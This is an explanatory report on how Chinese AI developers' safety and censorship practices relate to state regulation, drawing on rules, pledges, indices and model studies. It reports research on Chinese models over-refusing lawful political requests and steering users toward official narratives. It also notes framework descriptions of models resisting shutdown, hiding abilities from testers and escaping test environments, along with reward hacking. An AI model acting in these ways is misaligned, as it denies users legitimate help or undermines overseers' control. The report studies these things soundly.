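# Do Chinese AI companies set their own safety and release practices or follow the state?

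## How the state came to approve chatbots, 2021 to 2023

China's best-known AI developers include the search company Baidu, the e-commerce group Alibaba and two younger firms, DeepSeek and Zhipu (Z.ai). They build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and binding state rules govern what a chatbot may tell the public. Chinese developers have also signed voluntary promises on severe AI risks, and they publish many of their models for anyone to download. Analysts disagree on how much of this the firms choose themselves and how much is compliance with the state or direction by the Communist Party.

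A rough test can separate firms' own practices from the state's in most cases. A practice is the state's if a rule or an order demands it, and a firm's own if no rule demands it and firms under the same rules behave differently. The test doesn't settle practices that every firm follows without any visible rule, which may come from a shared commercial interest or an unwritten official wish. The test is easiest to apply to chatbot answers because the rules for them are public.

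The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, drafted most of those rules. It is both a government agency and a Party office. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on newly approved chatbots, ends with both its state name and its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Because both act through the same office, trying to separate "the state" from "the Party" is often pointless in this field.

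The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The Chinese drafters of the current technical standard for chatbots used "security" in its English title, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion, "harming the national image", discrimination, and breaches of copyright and privacy. None of them concerns help with building a biological weapon or loss of human control over a model.

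"AI safety" (*anquan*) in a Chinese document may mean content control, the rules and training that keep a model's answers within what the state permits. Or it may mean frontier risk, the severe harm that the most capable models could cause. A firm with excellent *anquan* scores may have measured only content control.

### The algorithm registry

The CAC regulated recommendation algorithms before it regulated chatbots. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, follows the rules back to Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm picked stories for each reader. That threatened the Party's ability to choose which stories people saw. The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021. Four agencies signed the final text that December, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. Platforms had to "actively transmit positive energy" and let users switch recommendations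 off.

The same rules created the algorithm registry, a CAC database of algorithms with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", roughly those used in services through which opinions spread or people might organise. According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, a provider had ten working days from starting its service to submit its name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it wanted made public. Firms also had to disclose which datasets they trained on. Outsiders see little of this information. The CAC released the first thirty entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, and a Carnegie Endowment (2022) article found that the public version was usually a single page.

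At this stage, firms launched first and were then required to inform the regulator through a registry. The process was fairly clumsy. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that some companies had to make more than five filings for one app, and that CAC officials at early meetings understood so little of the technology that company staff resorted to metaphors to explain it. ChinaTalk's sources, writing about the later period, still described the procedures as "poorly formalized and constantly changing".

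In January 2023 a second set of rules extended the registry to synthetic media, meaning text, images, audio and video that software generates or alters. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI rules, that the filing duty applies to the companies supplying the underlying technology as well as those running the service.

### From the April draft to the July text

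Officials signed the synthetic-media rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The rules already covered most generated text, but they were written with deepfakes in mind, and the CAC decided it needed new ones. It published a draft on 11 April 2023. In July, seven bodies led by the CAC issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have been in force since 15 August 2023. Readers can compare the draft and final versions clause by clause in two English translations, DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

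| Matter | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products, and serving the public in mainland China | Serving the public in mainland China, with an express exemption for firms, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
| Accuracy of answers | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
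| Training data | Providers ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to increase them |
| Forbidden answers found after launch | Filter them, and retrain or otherwise fix the model within three months | Stop and remove them promptly, correct the model, report to the authorities |
| Security assessment and filing | All services to the public, before launch | Services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation |
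| Penalty where other laws are silent | Warning, order to correct, suspension or termination, fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warning, order to correct, suspension; no fine |

The change on accuracy probably mattered most. Language models sometimes invent facts, and no developer could have guaranteed true output, so every chatbot would have violated the April wording. The July text requires only that developers try to make output accurate. It still forbids "fake and harmful information", so regulators can punish a false answer that they consider harmful.

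The exemption for research in the final July text was a smaller concession than some coverage suggested. *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (The China Project, 2023) lists it as one of four major changes. But before the final text appeared, Sun and Zeng had pointed out in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that the common English translation of the draft was misleading. The Chinese draft applied to developing or using a product only if this also involved serving the public. On that reading, the draft never covered a laboratory working only in-house, and the July text made this explicit. Neither version mentions downloadable models by name.

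Dropping the three-month deadline spared firms some cost. The China Project notes that regular retraining outside the normal development cycle would have burdened open-source developers most, since they would also have had to maintain older models. But the July text also requires providers to report any illegal content they discover to the authorities, which the draft did not. The maximum fine was about $14,000, a trivial sum for a company of Baidu's size. Firms always had more reason to fear suspension of their service, and the July text kept that penalty.

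The pressure for these changes is best documented for the security assessment. Sun and Zeng report that seven Chinese scholars asked for it to apply only to services that could actually sway opinion or mobilise people, and the July text includes that limit. They also report that industry representatives and lawyers doubted whether anyone could verify data drawn from the open internet. Baidu's role is less clear. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) history of Chinese AI policy, which Sheehan co-wrote, states that big technology companies, "particularly Baidu", quietly lobbied for changes similar to those the scholars wanted, but it does not list Baidu's requests. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that some influential companies had successfully lobbied on draft rules, but she was speaking about policy in general and named no clause (reprinted in The Star as *Move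 fast, but obey the rules*).

The draft required generated content to reflect "core socialist values", but the newspaper report says this requirement applied to all training data. The draft's actual requirements for data included legality and accuracy. Firms did get some relief on training data, but less than the report suggests.

The government had its own reasons to soften the rules. China's economy grew by only 3.1 percent in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and new US export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the final text second, ahead of five other bodies, and the order of signatures is a fair indicator of influence in Chinese rule-making. Companies and scholars were asking for something that one part of the government already wanted, so I would not read the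 softening as a victory of firms over the state.

The softened rules still impose heavy duties on providers. They must uphold "core socialist values", use lawfully obtained data and models, and train the people who label data. They must also protect users' inputs, label generated images and video, handle complaints, and explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Article 9 makes providers responsible "as the producers of online information content", so the law treats a chatbot's answer as something the company itself published. The state sets the required outcomes and leaves companies to work out how to achieve them. When Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, it warned investors of the resulting risk that regulators might not always find it compliant and that the consequences could be serious.

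### Where the rules come from

Sheehan describes Chinese AI rulemaking more broadly as a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, something changes in the world, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. Second, Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology shape whether officials see a problem and what kind. Third, scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over remedies, within limits that tighten as a topic becomes more political. Fourth, the ministries turn some of those ideas into rules, with the CAC usually writing the draft and bringing in others to co-sign. Ideas move back and forth between the layers, and Sheehan sees most of the activity on AI in the last two.

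In one of his cases, a 2020 magazine article drew on the work of Chinese sociologists to show how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders into dangerous schedules. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year the draft rules on recommendation algorithms contained protections for such workers. In another, Tencent promoted the bland term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfakes", and the regulators adopted it as the name of the 2023 rules.

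In both cases outsiders added to a rule or reworded it, but neither case shows them removing content control, which Sheehan traces to the Party's worries and finds in all the early rules. He claims that Xi did not manage the details, partly because state media had not credited Xi with directing the rules, as they often do on other policies. That is reasonable evidence for 2023, but weaker evidence for the years after DeepSeek made AI a matter of national prestige.

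Sheehan argues that the requirements change how companies build and deploy their products, though he grants some basis to the common objection that they don't matter because the Party can disregard its own rules whenever it likes. He seems right about companies, which cannot ignore the CAC, but his argument does not show that the rules restrain the Party. An official can still give an instruction that appears in no regulation. The absence of a written rule is therefore only weak evidence that the state stayed out of a decision, and differences between firms are better evidence.

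### What a chatbot must pass

The generative AI filing grew out of the registry, but a company needs the filing before it can offer a chatbot to the mainland public. A company with its own model applies for a national filing through the local office of the CAC. One that connects its app to a model already on the list needs only a local registration.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, sets the technical test. The current version took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are listed among the organisations that drafted it, so some of the firms that take the test also helped write it. It is formally a recommended standard, but its introduction lists filing as one of its purposes.

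Preparation starts with the training data. A company samples each source before collecting from it and rejects it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It later checks at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean. In an automated check of a tenth of the data, at least 98 percent must be clean.

The company then builds its own materials for testing the model:

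- a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly
- a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, updated monthly
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer
- at least 500 that it should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs"

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the main bank for a manual check and at least 1,000 for an automated one. At least 90 percent of the answers in each check must be free of all 31 risks. Testers also draw at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is meant to refuse and may refuse at most 5 percent of those it is meant to answer.

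Suppose a model gives 930 acceptable answers out of 1,000 in both checks, or 93 percent, which is a pass. It also passes on the questions it should refuse, refusing 288 of 300, or 96 percent. But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer. That is 6 percent, three refusals too many, so its output is non-compliant under the standard. A company therefore cannot pass by training its chatbot to refuse every question about China, because the chatbot must also give acceptable answers about Chinese history and politics.

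The 90 percent mark is less strict than it sounds because it applies to the sample as a whole. Eight of the 31 risks fall under "core socialist values", with a minimum of 50 questions each, so they could make up as little as a fifth of a 2,000-question bank. A model could then mishandle half of those questions, answer everything else well and still reach 90 percent. But according to the Carnegie history, specialised CAC teams also ran their own audits, with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions.

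The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepted filings for 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, by Carnegie's count, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245 filed services and 955 local registrations, according to the CAC. Its notice does not give the number of applications that failed or were withdrawn, so the rise in approvals cannot show how strict the approval process is.

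### Ernie Bot

Baidu went through this process before most of the numbers in it had been set. In March 2023, about a month before the CAC published its draft, Baidu released Ernie Bot, its rival to ChatGPT, to invited users only. The Carnegie history doesn't explain why Baidu restricted access. The company may have been cautious about regulators, short of computing power, or still finishing the product.

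The first group of approved chatbots opened to the public on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the interim measures took effect. Baidu, SenseTime, Zhipu, Baichuan and MiniMax were among the companies that announced launches that day. Five competitors are unlikely to have finished their products on the same day, so the regulator probably set the date. It also approved them under criteria that the public could not yet read, since TC260 did not publish its finished technical document until February 2024.

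## Voluntary safety promises and what firms did about them, 2023 to 2026

The generative AI filing barely addresses frontier risk. Few other binding rules covered it, so for most of this period what Chinese developers did about it depended on voluntary promises.

Scientists made demands of AI developers before most companies had promised anything. In October 2023, Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, began a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In their first statement, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. A few company executives took part in the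 Beijing meeting, but most of the Chinese signatories were academics, and the statements did not commit any company to act.

### The Seoul and AIIA commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Companies that signed agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define red lines for dangerous capabilities and set out what the company would do if a model crossed one. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies too.

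That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, signed a domestic text called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which the industry ministry guides, organised the effort, and CAICT, a think tank under the same ministry, announced it.

The two texts overlap a good deal, sometimes word for word. In both, companies promise to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), disclose what the models can and cannot do, and make someone inside the company responsible for safety. The AIIA text says more about protecting data and critical infrastructure, and has a line on open-source projects that the Seoul text lacks. But it omits the red lines central to the Seoul commitments, so a company could presumably find a severe threat in testing and release the model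 anyway without clearly breaking its AIIA promise. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show support for AI.

Singer still reads the AIIA text as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers. He thinks the drafters modeled it on the Seoul commitments, and that China tends to launch its own version of an idea before joining the international one. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023.

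Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, is more cautious. He argues that "safety" in the pledge probably means what it means in the state's technical standards for chatbots, where political security comes first. Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to those standards. Testing a model with the standards' bank of questions is also a form of red-teaming, so a company could count its preparation for the filing as the red-teaming it had promised.

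Singer's comparison is good evidence of where the text came from, but it can't show what the companies would do after signing. Colville's evidence has a similar gap, because companies have every reason to help write a test they must pass, and their help is weak evidence of what they meant by a separate pledge. Resolving the disagreement would require knowing what companies test for in practice, and outsiders can see little of that.

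Nobody with the power to punish a company checks whether it keeps these promises. CAICT runs safety assessments, but companies are invited to register for them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT has published its results without company names, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of Beijing-based Concordia AI. In 2025 they covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the expanded benchmark.

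In July 2025 companies restated the AIIA commitments at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risk. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent the second time. Its reasons are unknown, but the absence suggests that companies could stay out even though a ministry backed the project. The article also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

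The pledges may still matter as early drafts of regulation. Singer points out that AIIA working groups produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 that fed into the binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In February 2026, thirteen companies signed another set of AIIA commitments on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Companies that sign these voluntary commitments may be trying to shape rules they expect to face later.

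### Shanghai AI Laboratory

The red lines missing from the AIIA text do appear in a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with Concordia in July 2025. The two organisations also tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs outside human control
- strategic deception
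- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

Each area has a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A model below both is in the green zone and can go into routine use with monitoring. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model passes the red line, its development or deployment should be suspended. In the first round, every model fell into the green or yellow zone. The laboratory ran some of this work on Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. According to AI Frontiers, the methods and the choice of risks were moving closer to British and American practice.

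The laboratory is well placed to do this testing because it trains large models of its own. However, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo finds little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand rivals' models before release. He also finds no evidence that its results automatically affect regulators' approvals. He notes that the laboratory has an awkward mix of roles, since it evaluates competitors while developing models, running a commercial operation and receiving government support.

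This weakness matters most for closed models and for the period before a launch. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, the laboratory can download and test it like anyone else, but by then it is too late to stop the release. The laboratory has more influence over future standards. Its director, Zhou Bowen, has chaired TC260's AI safety working group since March 2026, and at the group's first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

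### What firms did beyond the rules

DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of its R1 model in September 2025, alongside its paper in the journal *Nature*. The company rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with an external filter. In October 2026 Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking in agents, where a model scores well in training without doing the task properly. The newsletter also reported that month that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had curbed cyber offence in its Kimi models.

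DeepSeek had a commercial reason to fix reward hacking, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risks, because an agent that cheats on its tasks is a bad product. Moonshot's limits on cyber offence are harder to explain as a product improvement, because they can also frustrate customers who test their own systems for weaknesses. Moonshot may have been worried about misuse, its reputation or the government's reaction.

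ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made the most visible organisational change in October 2026, when its research unit Seed set up a department for alignment (keeping a model's behaviour in line with human intentions and safety limits) and preparedness. Caixin's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门 把控智能体风险* (2026) reports that the company's aims were to make agents safer and to guard against frontier risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) repeats a Chinese press report that no other frontier laboratory in the country had such a department. If that is right, other companies under the same rules had chosen differently, which suggests that the department was ByteDance's own decision.

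The department is small so far. ByteDance was seeking ten researchers for it, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). It is separate from the data and safety department that the company formed in August, which mostly collects, generates and cleans training data, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The August department is therefore poor evidence of concern about severe risks.

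Alibaba published a report in 2025 on its alignment measures, red-teaming and content screening. But neither Alibaba nor Zhipu had published a full safety framework by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, finished collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Zhipu had promised one in Seoul and was by then about sixteen months late. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had already counted at least twelve companies elsewhere with such frameworks.

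The institute gave seven experts evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and averaged their grades on a numerical scale from 0 to 4.3. The table compares the Chinese companies, which did badly, with Anthropic, which scored highest.

| Area | Z.ai (Zhipu) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
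| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

All three Chinese companies scored best on current harms, an area that relies heavily on standard safety benchmarks, and failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. That is roughly the pattern to expect if Colville is right, but it isn't peculiar to China. The American company xAI and France's Mistral also received an F overall, and Mistral scored below DeepSeek.

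The index relies mainly on public documents, so a company that does careful work but keeps it private scores lower. Zhipu returned the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute tried to correct for one bias by explaining Chinese regulation to its experts. It still concluded that all three companies' ratings largely reflected that regulation "rather than independent safety leadership".

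### Compliance or concern

Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who wrote another part of the Shanghai conference report, reached a similar view in July 2026. He found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. His contacts said developers followed government rules and already found them burdensome. The developers paid comparatively little attention to biological or chemical misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

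Graylin's evidence comes from conversations with people he mostly doesn't name. Several argued that American chip restrictions leave labs with too little computing power for safety testing and tempt them to cut corners. That may be true, but companies that want more chips also have an interest in making this argument.

Concordia is more hopeful. In its newsletter, it described TC260's new working group as a sign that AI safety was becoming a higher priority, and it treated CAICT's expanded benchmark as a real step towards testing for frontier risk. Concordia also works in this field and helped write Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework. Most of its evidence concerns state-backed institutions and scholars, whereas Graylin was describing companies. Institutions could well be taking frontier risk more seriously while most developers wait to be told what to do.

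A late-2025 issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of loss of control but ranked it only a medium-to-low priority, because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, the newsletter was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. Graylin's description of regulators as mainly concerned with content may therefore have started to go out of date within two months.

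Concordia's own measurements are not very reassuring about the models themselves. Its monitoring platform tests models for cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control, and gives each model a risk index in each area. The index evidently reflects safeguards as well as ability, because OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models are among the most capable but had consistently low scores. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which summarises an earlier edition, reports that the highest index reached by any model rose over one year by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biological risk, 17 percent for chemical risk and 50 percent for loss of control. The cyber offence indices of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax spiked early and then declined.

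In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July and then announced that risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. The new version may have changed the tests, so that rise may not be directly comparable with the earlier percentages. The May finding fits Graylin's account of the labs fairly well, since he found that loss of control got the least attention.

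The work at ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek became publicly known after Graylin's visit. It shows that his finding doesn't hold for every company in every area, but it is too limited to overturn the finding for the industry as a whole, particularly since Zhipu, which regularly attends international safety meetings, had still not published the framework it promised.

### Draft laws and Framework 3.0

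China has no general AI law, but groups of legal scholars have drafted versions of one. Scholars associated with the China University of Political Science and Law published theirs in 2024. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has repeatedly updated another draft, and in spring 2026 it outlined changes for a fourth version. AI Safety in China reports that this version would require developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, to monitor and assess risks and to take technical measures against catastrophes that loss of control or cascading failures might cause. The same duties would extend to agents.

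The university group also addressed extreme risks in 2026, calling for technical standards, emergency procedures and a way to hold someone accountable. A third draft, from Nanjing University in April, is a short statement of principles that more specific rules could build on, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

None of these drafts is binding, and the state may never adopt a single AI law. Zhang Linghan, who led the writing of one scholars' draft, has argued that the government is moving towards updating many laws instead of rushing out one, according to AI Safety in China. The scholars would make some of companies' current promises legally binding, but companies don't have to plan for that yet.

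TC260 has gone further in practice. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, after preparing it under the CAC's guidance with companies among the participants. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives frontier risk a prominent place, describing models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments and attacked real systems. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control, and it calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk. It also names innovation as the first priority, which suggests that it is not meant to slow AI development.

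The framework separates the responsibilities of model developers, service providers and users, with guidelines for each stage. Companies should build safety into a product's design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The AIIA commitments never had the kind of checks described in the same report by Li Yangchun, of a state cyberspace research institute: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks.

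Companies are not legally required to follow the framework. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to supervise companies. TC260's chatbot standard, also formally a recommendation, already works in much the same way.

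## What outsiders found in Chinese models and firms, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step. It rivalled the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and foreign researchers and governments began to examine the companies behind Chinese AI more closely. Researchers can test a model's political answers by asking it questions, so the evidence on content control is fairly good. There is much less evidence about who directs the companies, and some of it is secret.

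### What the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics for *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in 2026 in the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS Nexus*. Four of the models were Chinese: Baichuan, Baidu's Ernie Bot, DeepSeek and Zhipu's early model ChatGLM. The other five were American, from OpenAI and Meta. Many of the questions were about protests, dissidents and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. The researchers generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and, except for Ernie Bot, in English.

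When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. Wrong answers were weaker evidence of censorship. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the OpenAI models, but the rate for Baichuan and ChatGLM was only about 8 percent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That could be censorship, or a fabrication by a model that lacked the information.

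Pan and Xu also checked whether something other than regulation could explain the refusals. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference was smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, which suggests that Chinese training data wasn't the whole cause. The gap between Chinese and American models mostly closed on the 30 least sensitive political questions, where it should have persisted if Chinese developers were simply building weaker or more timid products. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study from before the interim measures took effect. That fits a regulatory cause, but ChatGLM's university origins might also explain it, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved causation.

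More direct evidence comes from the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, which Pan and Xu cite. According to that account, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies got better at blocking political and pornographic content. So pressure from the regulator did change how companies filter, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the refusal gap it caused.

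Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a more controlled design in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government, so the same petition drive might be set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented town. The four main Chinese models came from ByteDance, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The table shows the share of English-language requests each group refused.

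| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain a 62-point gap between identical requests. The Chinese models also refused 59.7 percent of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6 percent of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might lead people to organise.

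The models were cruder than those censors, because they also refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Yet when the researchers asked the models to classify such requests instead of helping with them, three of the four labelled the criticism correctly 95 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may refuse too much because a forbidden answer has worse consequences for them than a needless refusal. If so, the companies chose how far to go beyond the refusals the state required, even though the filing test also penalises excessive refusals. But the study couldn't rule out that the extra refusals were side effects of other safety training or of the data.

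Some of the pattern probably comes from training data rather than from instructions to developers. Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that China's control of information also affects American models, because they learn from Chinese text. The American models in the experiment refused more often when a request concerned China, but this may also reflect their developers' caution about helping people organise where doing so is dangerous.

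### How developers differ

*R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1, compared it with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. R1 showed a strong pattern of censorship, while QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the study's 10,030 censorship prompts, mostly ones about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Both companies worked under the same national rules, so the difference suggests they had considerable freedom in how they trained their models.

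But counting refusals misses models that answer with the official line. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models on ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in both Chinese and English, and all six Chinese models failed. MiniMax M2 scored five in Chinese and six in English, while DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero in both. DeepSeek's earlier chat model scored five in Chinese. Ten questions are too few to rank companies reliably, but the difference between DeepSeek's models shows that one model may not be representative of its developer.

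*Guided Intelligence*, a 2026 China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, looks mainly at whether AI models steer users' opinions. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded the work. The researchers call this steering "information guidance", after the Party's policy of shaping opinion by choosing and framing what people see. A model might defend official policy outright, or list a few criticisms and follow them with far more positive material. The researchers tested models from ten companies, including foreign companies that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of it.

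*Guided Intelligence* treats steering as a more sophisticated form of control than refusal, but its examples don't show a steady move from refusal to steering. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 discussed Tiananmen in several languages and steered gently on other subjects. The newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. It also defended China's conduct in Xinjiang aggressively in English while citing Amnesty International's criticisms in Thai and Hindi. In Liu's experiment, models deflected 23 percent of political requests in Chinese and 2 percent in English. *Guided Intelligence* is qualitative and relied on a few repeated prompts, so it can show that steering exists but not how common it is.

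The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tried to measure how often Chinese models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American reference models. A later CAISI evaluation tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic alongside models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. In one comparison, Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of Party talking points, the same share as DeepSeek.

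### What survives a download

Political training often stays in a model after a user downloads it. The downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking followed official narratives on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. On Moonshot's international website, where the model could search the web, it gave balanced answers to some of the same questions and cut off its answers to others partway through. Foreign users therefore sometimes got more of the official line from the downloaded model than from the company's own service.

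Pro-Party bias can also survive further training. Abeja, a Japanese company, built a model on Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked about Xinjiang, the model replied that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek, gave a balanced answer when asked in English about Taiwan's history "as its own country". When the researchers mistakenly typed "it's" instead of "its", the chatbot said that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, adds that some companies abroad tried and failed to remove DeepSeek's pro-Party bias, while others didn't try.

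Wang sees the spread of these models as a way of exporting the Party's information control. But the interim measures cover services to the mainland public and don't clearly require developers to leave political training in the files that foreigners download. A simpler explanation is that developers train one model that meets the domestic rules and publish it everywhere because a separate version would cost more. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, China's domestic rules affect users over whom its regulators have no direct power.

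### The American case against the firms

American officials and legislators go further and claim that these companies serve the Chinese state. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering on Americans' private data", according to CyberScoop. HSToday reports that the committee also found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation, meaning that it trained its model on the outputs of American ones. The committee's findings, as listed by HSToday, also include DeepSeek's reported use of tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips.

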